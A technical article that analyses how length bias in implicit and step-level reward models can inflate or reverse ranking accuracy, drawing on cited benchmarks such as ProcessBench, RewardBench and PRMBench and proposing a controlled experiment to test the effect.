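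An implicit reward can also create large length gaps when developers use it to label new pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the implicit reward decided which of two responses won, and the winners were 1,031 characters longer on average. With a length penalty in the reward, the winners were 21 characters shorter on average. The paper attributes the original gap to human labelers who favor wordy answers, but the measurement alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was that preference or the reward's sum growing with length.

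An experiment by Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), reported in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, comes closer to separating the two because it changes only the loss. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The chosen response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set, once with DPO and once with their own variant, which randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that it counts the same number for both responses in a pair.

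| Average over five benchmarks | DPO | Equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

Models trained with ordinary DPO scored much lower on the benchmarks when the training pairs had shorter chosen responses. The models may have learned from these pairs to answer too briefly, but summing log-probabilities over tokens must have contributed, because the drop almost disappeared when Lu and colleagues kept the pairs and changed how the loss counts tokens. However, the benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, not how well its implicit reward ranks solutions.

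One result suggests that the length term can be harmless in practice. Yuan and colleagues tried leaving out the reference model at test time to save computation, treating it as a constant that cancels in comparisons. But the constant enters once per token, so it cancels only between candidates of equal length. Without it, a step's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so each added token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. This should favor solutions with shorter steps. Yet with 64 candidates from each of the three solution-writing models, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, from 28.8% to 27.8%, 57.0% to 57.6%, and 72.2% to 73.2%. Either step length varied little between the candidates or it had little to do with which of them were correct.

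### Training on totals and scoring prefixes

A step-level model has a further difficulty because training fixes only the total score for a finished solution. Suppose a correct four-step solution should score 2.0. The model could give 0.5 to every step, 2.0 to the first step and nothing to the rest, or a total of 5.0 to three steps and −3.0 to the fourth. The training loss is the same in all three cases. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call this a mismatch between training and use, and argue that the scores of individual steps may reflect formatting or other habits that happen to accompany success.

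Their remedy, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), trains on prefixes directly. After every token, the model computes the average log-ratio so far:

prefix score = (β/t) × the sum of the first t log-ratios.

Gao and colleagues divide the sum by t because its magnitude generally grows with the length of the prefix. The loss then pushes the score of every prefix above a margin if the solution ended in the right answer and below minus that margin if it didn't. Because the label depends only on the outcome, a prefix that contains an error counts as good if the solution still reached the right answer. Gao and colleagues accept this noise to get a training signal at every token.

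They tested the models on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first wrong step, and scored the steps in two ways. One used the sum over the whole prefix, as Yuan and colleagues had done. The other used the sum over the current step only. These are the average F1 scores for reward models built on the small Qwen3-0.6B:

| | Whole prefix | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of solutions | 23.2 | 27.8 |
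| Implicit PRM (cross-entropy) | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

Scoring only the current step helped all three models, which fits the idea that a growing prefix distorts the score. But it could also have helped because good earlier steps can hide a later mistake when the whole prefix is scored. If the first three steps add up to +3 and the fourth contains an error worth −1, the prefix still scores +2. That would happen even if all steps had the same length. IPVRM gained 10.2 points on grade-school problems and about 6 on each of the harder sets, which tend to have longer solutions. If longer prefixes were the main problem, one would expect the largest gains on the hardest problems.

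IPVRM's advantage over the other two models is also hard to attribute to its handling of length. IPVRM differs from the implicit PRM in three ways: it trains on every prefix, divides by length and uses a margin. Removing the margin lowered its average from 39.1 to 37.0, but Gao and colleagues report no test that removes only the division by length. The advantage also shrinks with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on which IPVRM scored 45.6 and the implicit PRM 42.2.

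Dividing a step's summed reward by its length changes no verdict when the cut-off between right and wrong steps is zero, because a sum and its average always have the same sign. It can change the result when the cut-off is anywhere else, or when the highest-scoring candidate is chosen from several of different lengths.

### What averaging fixes and what it distorts

Length-normalized DPO scores each answer by the mean of its token log-ratios instead of their sum, and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model this way in *Limite 1B*. They explain that when two answers differ in length, part of the difference between their summed rewards reflects length, and that using the mean removes this bias.

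Taking the mean removes the multiplication by n, but it can't remove a length cue from the training pairs. Prignano and colleagues took their chosen solutions from Qwen3-32B and their rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Curci and colleagues measured pairs built from the same two models on other prompts, and found that the chosen answer was longer in 81.5% of them. If the larger model writes longer solutions because, for example, it checks its results more often, training will make such checks more likely, and the trained model's solutions will get longer.

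The benchmark results suggest that something like this happened. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens per solution, the DPO stage raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 4.2 to 9.5 percentage points. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy on four of the seven. The most likely reason is that the model had started to write longer solutions, so more of them hit the lower limit. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets of runs also differed in how many solutions the system generated at once. If the solutions did get longer, the extra length was useful here, since accuracy rose under the higher limit.

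Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, but rejected it because it smooths out differences between tokens. In their tests on the full dataset, averaging scored 52.4 on the five benchmarks, ordinary DPO 52.8, and equal token counts 53.0. These gaps are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the smoothing matters more for step-level models, because an error is often in a single token.

Maya's third step shows why. Suppose the wrong total, "24", has a log-ratio of −3 and every other word has one of 0.01. The error can appear in the five-word version of the step or in the 19-word version:

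| | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five words, with "24" | −2.96 | −0.59 |
| 19 words, with "24" | −2.82 | −0.15 |

The sum penalizes the error almost equally in the short and long versions of the step. The average penalizes it only a quarter as much in the long version, because the error is averaged over more words. A model that scores steps by their average could therefore rank the long wrong step well above the short one, even though both contain the same mistake.

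*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of dilution in a related task. Developers often pick training solutions by the average log-probability that a language model gives to their tokens, on the theory that a model learns best from text it is likely to generate. Wang and colleagues had four models write 20 solutions to each of 800 problems and applied four selection rules of this type. All four rules favored solutions with longer steps.

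The cause was the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning can go in several directions there. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an eight-token step begins with a token whose log-probability is −6.69. That token contributes −0.84 to the step's average of −2.15. In a 67-token step, a first token with a log-probability of −5.48 contributes only −0.08 to the average of −0.41. When they left out the first token of every step, the selected and unselected solutions became much more similar in step length, and the average benchmark score of a Qwen3-4B model trained on the selected data rose from 31.4 to 44.6.

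The result doesn't carry over directly to implicit rewards, which compare two models. If both find the first token equally surprising, its log-ratio is zero however improbable it is. Suppose instead that the first token of an n-token step has a log-ratio of f and all the others have one of c. The average is then

c + (f − c)/n.

The average rises with step length if f is below c and falls if f is above c. Averaging therefore favors long steps only if training lowered the probability of first tokens relative to the rest, and it favors short steps if training raised that relative probability.

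## Why ranking accuracy falls below chance when the errors are longer

A reward model with a length bias ranks a pair more or less accurately depending on whether the good or the bad step is longer. Its accuracy on a whole test therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains.

### How the mix of pairs sets the accuracy

Take a step-level model that favors longer steps. Suppose it ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the better step is longer, but only 35% when the better step is shorter. If s is the share of test pairs in which the better step is longer, then

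accuracy = s × 90% + (1 − s) × 35%.

On a test where s is 0.8, the model scores 72% + 7% = 79%. On a test where s is 0.1, the same model scores 9% + 31.5% = 40.5%.

Accuracy is exactly 50% when s = 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. If the better step is longer in fewer than 27% of the pairs, the model prefers the worse step more often than the better one. For any model that favors length, the threshold is

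s = (50% − accuracy when the better step is shorter) / (difference between the two accuracies).

A reward model's rankings can reverse only if its accuracy is below 50% either on pairs where the better response is longer or on pairs where it is shorter. A clearly biased model can be above 50% on both. On a test of general human preferences, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured one ordinary reward model's accuracy at 80.9% when the better response was longer and 47.6% when it was shorter. Another model scored 80.7% and 56.9%. The first model's overall accuracy would fall below 50% only if the better response were longer in fewer than about 7% of pairs, and the second's would stay above 50% on any mix of pairs.

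If the two kinds of pairs are equally hard, the difference between the accuracies is the share of pairs whose ranking depends on length, which is 55% for the example model. The model ranks another 35% of pairs correctly even when the wrong step is longer, and the remaining 10% incorrectly even when the right step is longer.

### When length outweighs quality

The two scores in a pair differ by Δq + bg, the quality margin plus the length term. If b, the weight on length, is positive and the wrong step is longer, the model ranks the pair correctly only if

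Δq > b × (how much longer the wrong step is).

Accuracy on these pairs drops below 50% when more than half of them fail this condition.

Earlier, a training set in which the chosen candidate was one unit longer in 80% of pairs led to a weight of b = ln 4. With that weight, a wrong step that is one unit longer loses only if quality alone would give the correct step more than an 80% chance of being better. If the wrong step is two units longer, quality alone has to give more than 94%, and at three units more than 98%. Two tests with the same s can therefore produce different accuracies if the length gaps are larger in one of them. (This assumes that the score keeps rising in a straight line with length, which a real network's score need not do.)

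A model's rankings can fall below chance even when it has learned to recognize many errors. Suppose the quality margins follow a bell curve and all length gaps are the same size. Accuracies of 90% and 35% then imply that the model would rank about 67% of pairs correctly without its length term, compared with the 40.5% it scored on the second test.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, derive a similar condition for a score whose formula includes length. They add up the surprise (negative log probability) of an answer's tokens and treat a high total as a sign that the answer is wrong. The total is the number of tokens times their average surprise. If a wrong answer's tokens are 1.5 times as surprising on average but the right answer is twice as long, the right answer has the higher total and ranks lower. This score favors short answers, so its ranking reverses when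 correct answers are long enough to outweigh their lower average surprise.

In their model, the logarithms of the two ratios follow a bell curve, so accuracy is below 50% exactly when the average length term exceeds the average quality term. This rule can fail for other distributions, because accuracy depends on how many pairs are ranked correctly and not on the size of each margin. In one of their counterexamples, the length term is always 0.69, while the quality term is 1 in 51% of pairs and 0.1 in the rest. The average quality term is only 0.56, yet the score ranks 51% of pairs correctly.

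### Four combinations of training and test

Longer errors lower the accuracy of a model that favors long steps, but they raise the accuracy of one that favors short steps. Take the example model and its mirror image, which learned from pairs whose better step was usually shorter:

| | Better step longer in 80% of test pairs | Worse step longer in 80% of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better step usually longer in training | 79%, inflated | 46%, reversed |
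| Better step usually shorter in training | 46%, reversed | 79%, inflated |

Both models would score 62.5% on a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair. A score of 79% is as misleading as one of 46%, but people are much less likely to investigate it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some whole-response reward models favor longer responses and others favor shorter ones. They collected right and wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the right answers to an average of 477 words and tested whether five reward models still preferred them to the wrong ones.

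| Right answer ranked above wrong one | Original right answer | Lengthened right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not tell right answers from wrong ones at similar lengths, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from the added words. The four newer models lost accuracy, but none fell below 50%. Fein and colleagues attribute the loss to training data that developers had curated to counter a preference for wordiness, which may have pushed the bias the other way. The experiment did not lengthen the wrong answers, so it covers only the left-hand column of the previous table.

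Researchers have measured below-chance accuracy in whole-response reward models when the wrong answers are longer. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) has right and wrong answers in several styles. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the benchmark's "easy" pairs, the styles match in its "normal" pairs, and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in its "hard" pairs. A leading reward model at the time scored 46.6% on the hard pairs, and most of the models compared did no better than chance.

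That result is close to the reversal derived above, but length is only part of the difference between the answers. Each answer comes in a short version, a longer plain version and a longer version with formatting. One of the three groups of hard pairs compares a long plain answer with a long formatted one, so formatting may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

### Why held-out pairs hide the problem

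Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, and they may also make sure that no problem appears in both the training and test sets. This shows whether the model has memorized its training pairs, but not whether it relies on length, because held-out pairs from the same source have the same length gaps.

If the better step is longer in 80% of the training pairs, it is also longer in about 80% of the held-out pairs. The example model scores 79% on the held-out pairs but would score about 67% without its length term, so a developer who selects for held-out accuracy would pick the biased version.

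*LeanPolish* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the cue was order instead of length. The system shortens proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, by trying candidate replacements from a fixed menu. Each group of candidates consisted of the one that worked and those tried before it, so the working candidate was always last in menu order. A ranker trained on 54,375 pairs picked it in all 718 held-out groups, whose goals had not appeared in training. Random picking would have succeeded 21.8% of the time, but always choosing the last candidate also gets 100%, without using the goal.

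The researchers then built new groups without this flaw and trained another ranker on them. It made the best choice 70.1% of the time, while simple rules stayed below 23% and random choice got 8.2%. This accuracy is lower than the first ranker's, but it is much better evidence of ability. A simple rule had exposed the problem with the first result. The equivalent check for length is a baseline that always picks the longer candidate, whose accuracy is exactly s.

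Test data from another source is more likely to reveal the problem, because the relation between length and correctness often changes between sources. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared several signals that an answer is wrong, including its length, across eight language models. For every model, length predicted errors less well outside the original set of mathematics problems than within it, and of all the signals compared, it transferred least well.

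### What the bias does to first-error detection

When the task is to find the first wrong step in a single solution, the same bias appears as missed errors or false alarms. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes on this task: judging a flawed solution entirely correct (false acceptance), reporting an error in a correct solution (false rejection), and naming the wrong step in a flawed solution (inaccurate step identification).

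Suppose a model gives a prefix a score of +2 if it is free of errors and −2 if it contains one, and flags the first step that scores below 0. Without a length term, it makes no mistakes. Now suppose its score also rises by 0.6 with every step. An error at the third step scores −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so the model catches it. An error at the fourth step scores −2 + 2.4 = +0.4, and every later step scores higher, so the model accepts the whole solution.

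If the score instead falls by 0.6 with every step, a correct third step scores +0.2 and a correct fourth step scores −0.4, so the model rejects every correct solution with four or more steps. It also places an error at the sixth step at the fourth. A rising score causes the model to wrongly accept solutions with late errors.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Lowering it to −2 would keep the model from rejecting correct solutions of up to six steps because of the falling score. But the model would then miss an error at the first step only if that step scored −2 or higher, and it would still flag a correct seventh step as an error. A threshold that suits short grade-school solutions can therefore fail on longer olympiad solutions.

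Scores can also fall without length bias. A prefix stays wrong after its first error, so even a perfect model's average score falls along solutions that contain errors. An imperfect model without length bias will also assign a lower probability that a prefix is free of errors as the prefix grows. The decline is easiest to interpret when comparing prefixes of entirely correct solutions that have the same number of steps but different lengths.

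False rejections can also become more common as solutions get longer, even without drift. If a model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps regardless of position, it accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 74% of correct fifteen-step ones. Tests for length bias should therefore compare false-alarm rates per step as well as per solution.

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared where several models located errors with where the errors actually were. Their benchmark has 2,995 solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used step-level model, and o3-mini, a general reasoning model, tended to place errors too late, while the step-level model MathShepherd tended to place them too early.

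The positions of detected errors and false alarms do not by themselves show a length bias in any of these models. A rising score would produce late detection, but so would a model that is too lenient, because these solutions contain three wrong steps on average and the model could miss the first and catch the next. MathShepherd's false alarms were especially common early in a solution, whereas a score that falls with length would cause most false alarms later.

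### Poor scores that have other causes

Agrawal and colleagues attribute step-level models' tendency to accept wrong steps to imbalanced training labels. In PRM800K, for example, 73.1% of the steps are labeled correct. On PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with labeled steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.36% of the correct steps but rejected only 30.66% of the wrong ones.

The imbalance between correct and incorrect steps could cause this. A model that has learned only how common correct steps are will give every step a 73.1% chance of being correct, so with a threshold of 50% it accepts them all. On the log-odds scale, which cross-entropy training uses internally, the imbalance adds about ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0 to the score.

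If label imbalance shifts every step's score by the same amount, the shift cancels when the model compares two candidates. Such a shift can make accuracy on wrong steps very low, but it can't push ranking accuracy below 50%. A length term cancels only if the two candidates are equally long.

Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency in another step-level model, Skywork-PRM-7B, which judged most steps to be wrong. It classified 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of wrong steps accurately. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math, so the base model alone doesn't determine which tendency a model has. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 43.6 overall, below the 50 that Li and colleagues list for random guessing.

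Both models' verdicts still favor correct steps over wrong ones, so their low overall scores don't show a reversal. The overall score averages two F1 scores, which penalize a model for rejecting nearly every step. Ranking can be measured instead by how often a model's verdicts favor a randomly chosen correct step over a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half a success. This rate equals the average of its accuracies on correct and wrong steps, which is 58% for Skywork-PRM-7B here and 63% for the Qwen model on PRMBench. The low overall scores come largely from the models' thresholds for accepting a step.

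### Pairwise training as a remedy for lenient verdicts

In PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues retrain the Qwen model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the step pairs described earlier. Most of the rejected candidates in these pairs are later steps from the same solution. They chose these steps for their plausibility, since a wrong step from another problem would be too easy to spot.

They also ordered the training from easy to hard. The difficulty of a pair is the chosen step's score minus the rejected step's score, and training starts with the largest differences. These are their results on PRMBench, with the average of the two accuracies added:

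| | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| Cross-entropy loss, 132,000 pairs | 94.0% | 33.5% | 63.8% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 92.4% | 38.9% | 65.6% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 87.3% | 52.9% | 70.1% |

PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the model accepts from 69.3% to 47.1%. A stricter threshold could explain some of that drop, but it would not normally raise the average by seven points, so the new model is probably better at separating correct steps from wrong ones.

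The cross-entropy row casts some doubt on label imbalance as the whole explanation. Each pair has one correct and one wrong step, so training on these steps should balance the labels, yet it barely changed the model's verdicts. In a separate comparison on identical steps, the model still accepted 67.3% of wrong steps after cross-entropy training and 61.8% after pairwise training. Further training on balanced labels may be too weak to undo what the original model had learned, but the results support the pairwise loss more clearly than they support the imbalance explanation.

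The gains elsewhere were uneven. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on the olympiad part, because the model caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. When the researchers used the scores to train a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 42.5% on grade-school problems and 4.0% on olympiad problems, compared with 31.2% and 5.0% with the original reward model.

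Agrawal and colleagues do not report the lengths of the steps in their pairs, but two features of their method could create a length gap between preferred and rejected steps. One is that it uses later steps as rejected candidates. In the data behind *LUCID* (2026), a study of language models as judges of reasoning, long steps tend to come late in a solution. If PRM800K has the same pattern, the rejected steps in these pairs are usually longer, and PRISM would learn to prefer short steps. On tests where the errors are longer, this preference would make PRISM look better than it is.

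The other feature is a filter that drops pairs in which the model gives the wrong step the higher score, because the researchers consider such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. If the model favors long steps, the filter will often drop pairs in which the wrong step is longer, which are the pairs that would correct the bias. Suppose the example model filters a pool split equally between pairs whose correct step is longer and pairs whose correct step is shorter. It keeps 90% of the first group and 35% of the second, so the correct step is longer in 72% of the remaining pairs, and a model trained on them learns to favor longer steps.

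### Checks that separate length from other causes

The most direct check is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the correct candidate is longer and pairs where the wrong one is longer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a harder version of this check for whole responses, using pairs in which people preferred one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors length or formatting will do badly on these pairs.

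A large difference between the two groups of pairs suggests a length term but doesn't prove it, since pairs with longer wrong steps may simply be harder. For example, a long wrong step might contain several correct calculations and one mistake, while a short one contains only the mistake.

Length-matched pairs help because the length term is close to zero in them. *reWordBench* (2025) used them to check whether a new reward model's advantage came from length. The researchers produced responses with the new and the ordinary reward model, and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. A language model judge still preferred the new reward model's responses in 58%, 57% and 52% of cases in three settings.

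Matching this strictly left only 100 to 250 pairs per setting. The standard error is then between about 3 and 5 percentage points, so the 52% could easily be due to chance. For step-level models, both the latest steps and the whole prefixes should match in length. If only the prefixes match, a model that scores only the length of the latest step can still be biased.

A step's position and type can also be mistaken for effects of its length. *LUCID* found that GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, called steps of up to 200 characters correct 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they really were, and longer steps about 30 points less often. Length may not explain all of this difference, because the judge was also harsher on late steps, and the longest steps were often calculations, which it underrated at every position. Comparing long and short steps of the same type and at the same position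 would show how much of the shortfall is due to length.

The most conclusive check is to train two copies of the model, one on pairs whose better step is usually longer and one on pairs whose better step is usually shorter, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the cause is a length shortcut learned from the pairs, the first copy should fail when the wrong step is longer, and the second when it is shorter. If long wrong steps are just harder to judge, both copies should do worse on them.

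| Cause of low accuracy | Pairs split by which step is longer | Length-matched pairs | Training gap turned round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length shortcut | Accurate on one group, poor on the other | Accuracy in between | The groups swap |
| Constant shift from label imbalance | No effect on ranking | No effect on ranking | No effect on ranking |
| Long wrong steps are harder | Poor when the wrong step is longer | Accuracy in between | Same group stays poor |
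| Little ability to find errors | Near 50% on both | Near 50% | Stays near 50% if pairs teach neither length nor correctness |

Splitting the test pairs by length and testing on length-matched pairs give similar results whether the model uses length as a shortcut or long steps are harder to judge, so retraining is worth doing to tell the two apart. However, a length term that comes from the formula of an implicit reward may not reverse after retraining, because it can exist even without a length gap between good and bad steps in the training pairs.

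### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a step-level reward model on pairs with a known length gap and then tests it on pairs whose wrong prefixes are longer. The reversal in step-level models is therefore inferred from effects that researchers have measured separately.

The pairwise loss is the same for steps and whole responses. Singhal and colleagues found that when whole-response models trained with this loss are confidently wrong, they tend to prefer the longer response. In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues found that step-level models score longer versions of the same step higher. *RM-Bench* shows that accuracy on whole responses falls below chance when style and length favor the wrong one. These results make a reversal in step-level models plausible, but they don't show how often it happens or how large a length gap in the training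 pairs it takes.

The missing experiment would start with several thousand prefixes and four next steps for each: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. The long versions would add words but no calculations, and the two wrong versions would contain the same mistake. Researchers could then make three training sets from the same prefixes, with the correct step longer in 80%, 50% and 20% of the pairs, respectively. They would train the same base model on each set several times, with different starting weights.

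The test would use new problems and again vary which step is longer. With 2,000 independent pairs per condition, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the test could distinguish 45% accuracy from chance. If the models rely on length, the model trained on the 80% set should do worse when the wrong step is longer, the model trained on the 20% set should do worse when it is shorter, and the model trained on the balanced set should be about equally accurate in both conditions. A difference between conditions would count as a reversal only if accuracy fell below 50% in one of them.

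A second set of tests would lengthen the wrong prefixes in other ways, by making earlier steps wordier or by adding more steps. The derivation gives no firm prediction for these tests, because pairs that share a prefix don't determine how the score depends on the text before the latest step.

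## Which tests contain longer errors

Favoring long steps reverses a reward model's rankings only on tests where incorrect steps tend to be longer than correct ones. In one kind of test, the incorrect steps are always longer.

### Prefixes of the same solution

Under Jia and colleagues' definition, once a prefix of a solution contains an error, every longer prefix is also wrong. Every wrong prefix is therefore longer than every correct prefix of the same solution, in both tokens and steps. If testers pair the two, always picking the shorter prefix scores 100% and always picking the longer one scores 0%.

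A solution with T steps and its first error at step k has k − 1 correct prefixes and T − k + 1 wrong ones. Pairing each correct prefix with each wrong one gives (k − 1)(T − k + 1) pairs. Maya's solution has four steps and goes wrong at the third, so it gives 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. A 20-step solution that goes wrong at step 11 gives 100. A test that uses every pair consists mostly of pairs from long solutions, where the length gaps are also largest.

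A model trained only on steps that share a prefix could rank most of these pairs wrongly or show no length bias on them, because its training does not determine how the score depends on the prefix.

Wrong prefixes also tend to have more steps in tests that never pair prefixes from the same solution. Suppose a benchmark contains only four-step solutions, with the first error equally likely at each step, and testers measure how often a randomly chosen correct prefix outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. The correct prefix has fewer steps in 75% of these comparisons and the same number in 17%. Counting ties as half, a rule that prefers fewer steps scores 83%. Adding an equal number of entirely correct solutions lowers that to 68%, still well above chance. Comparing only prefixes with the same number of steps removes this cue, although one prefix may still be wordier.

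### Wrong answers in mathematics

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared the lengths of complete answers, right and wrong, on six mathematics benchmarks. Wrong answers tended to be longer for nearly all the models they tested. The tendency was strongest above 10,000 tokens, and stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked solutions.

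Longer answers are wrong more often partly because a model that reaches its token limit can't finish its answer. Answers close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same tendency among complete answers well below the limit, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

Their comparison pools answers to different problems, whereas the two candidates in a preference pair answer the same one. Hard problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so wrong answers can be much longer on average in the pooled data even if right and wrong answers to the same problem are equally long. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, and always writes 10,000 tokens on hard problems and gets 20% right. With equal numbers of each, its right answers average about 3,500 tokens and its wrong ones about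 9,100. Yet a length-only baseline would score 50% on pairs from the same problem, because both answers are equally long.

The pooled result is therefore a reason to expect longer errors in a test, but it doesn't show how much longer they will be. The gap can be small when the problems are easy. Fein and colleagues collected answers to grade-school problems, and the wrong ones were only 8% longer on average.

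### Failed runs of coding agents

Agents that repair software leave a record of everything they do, and reward models can score these records much as they score solutions. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. It counted each thought, action and result as a separate step.

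The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one. The estimate uses the averages and standard deviations of run lengths and assumes that lengths follow a bell curve.

| Agent and benchmark | Steps, success | Steps, failure | Difference | Failed run is longer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | +31.0% | 60% |
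| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | +82.5% | 69% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | +12.6% | 60% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | +18.5% | 64% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | +56.6% | 68% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | +50.7% | 69% |

Even a difference of 82.5% would let a length-only baseline score only about 69%, because run lengths vary widely. The estimates are rough because a few very long failures pull up the averages. Like the mathematics results, these data are also weakened by pooling different problems, since a hard software problem may need more steps whether or not the agent solves it.

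Some agents fail by repeating unproductive work. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe runs in which an agent kept patching the consequences of a wrong first guess, and others in which Prometheus searched for context until it hit a limit. Other failures are very short. On the Verified benchmark, the shortest failed Prometheus run had 11 steps and the shortest successful one had 28. When an agent gives up early, its failed run can be shorter than any successful one, and a reward model that favors long runs would correctly rank it below a successful run.

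### Ready-made pairs in RewardBench

Test designers can choose pairs so that length reveals less about which answer is better. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) did this for one of the 23 subsets of RewardBench, an early benchmark for whole-response reward models. They looked for two language models that differed greatly in quality but wrote answers of similar length, and chose Llama 2 Chat 70B, whose answers averaged 1,790 characters, and Guanaco 13B, whose answers averaged 1,774. The averages nearly match, but the two answers in a pair can still differ in length.

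Pairs in the code subsets are more closely matched in length. Each contains a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by only one or two tokens, so a preference for length has very little effect on accuracy.

Refusals are usually shorter than helpful replies. In four of the five safety subsets the better answer is a refusal, so the worse answer is probably longer. In the fifth, the better answer is a helpful reply and is probably the longer one. One reward model, UltraRM-13b, ranked 94.8% of pairs correctly in the fifth subset, but only 18% and 21% in the two subsets with dangerous and offensive requests. Lambert and colleagues explain this as a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. A preference for longer answers would produce much the same pattern, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

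The mathematics subset has the most striking reversal. Its 447 pairs set a human-written reference answer against a wrong answer by a version of GPT-4, taken from PRM800K. These are the results for three of the weakest reward models in the comparison:

| Reward model | Mathematics pairs | Code pairs, average of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| Beaver 7B | 8.7% | 60.5% |
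| Open LLaMA 3B | 10.7% | 54.9% |

A model that merely couldn't do mathematics would score about 50%. These three preferred the wrong answer in roughly 90% or more of pairs, so they must have been responding to something that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. It could be length, but people wrote all the right answers and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, so tone and layout differ as well. Lambert and colleagues plot the average token counts of the chosen and rejected answers in every subset. A length-only baseline for each subset would show how much of such a reversal length could explain.

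Length does not explain every reversal. On code, the DeBERTa model's accuracy ranged from 0.6% in one programming language to 100% in another, although the correct and buggy programs in each pair were nearly identical in length. Some other small, regular difference between them must have determined those rankings.

### Errors that a language model inserts

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests step-level models on solutions with inserted errors. To create them, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained one of eight kinds of error. GPT-4o could change the question, alter steps or add new ones, and its instructions set no target length.

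The table gives the average number of steps for each fault, along with the change in one printed example.

| Inserted fault | Average steps | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 15.3 | 7 → 9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 14.2 | 9 → 9 |
| Confident false claim | 14.2 | 7 → 8 |
| Statement contrary to fact | 13.8 | 7 → 9 |
| Subtle deception | 13.4 | 14 → 7 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 13.3 | 9 → 9 |
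| Missing condition | 12.7 | 5 → 6 |
| Circular logic | 10.3 | 21 → 12 |

Solutions with redundant steps are almost 50% longer than those with circular logic. The differences in step count probably come from the editing and not from the choice of problems, because each fault has between 750 and 758 solutions and the questions are about equally long on average.

Solutions often go wrong by leaving out work, which also makes them shorter. In the printed example of circular logic, GPT-4o replaced the last 14 steps of a derivation with five that assume the answer and then confirm it. In the deception example, the original solution works out a counterexample to a false statement, while the edited one "proves" the statement in half as many steps.

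These changes would matter most if each original were paired with its edited version. A reward model that favors more steps would tend to rank the redundancy pairs wrongly and many of the circular-logic pairs correctly, without detecting either fault. In the redundancy pairs, the extra length is itself the fault, so preferring the shorter solution is correct, though a model may do so without identifying which steps were unnecessary.

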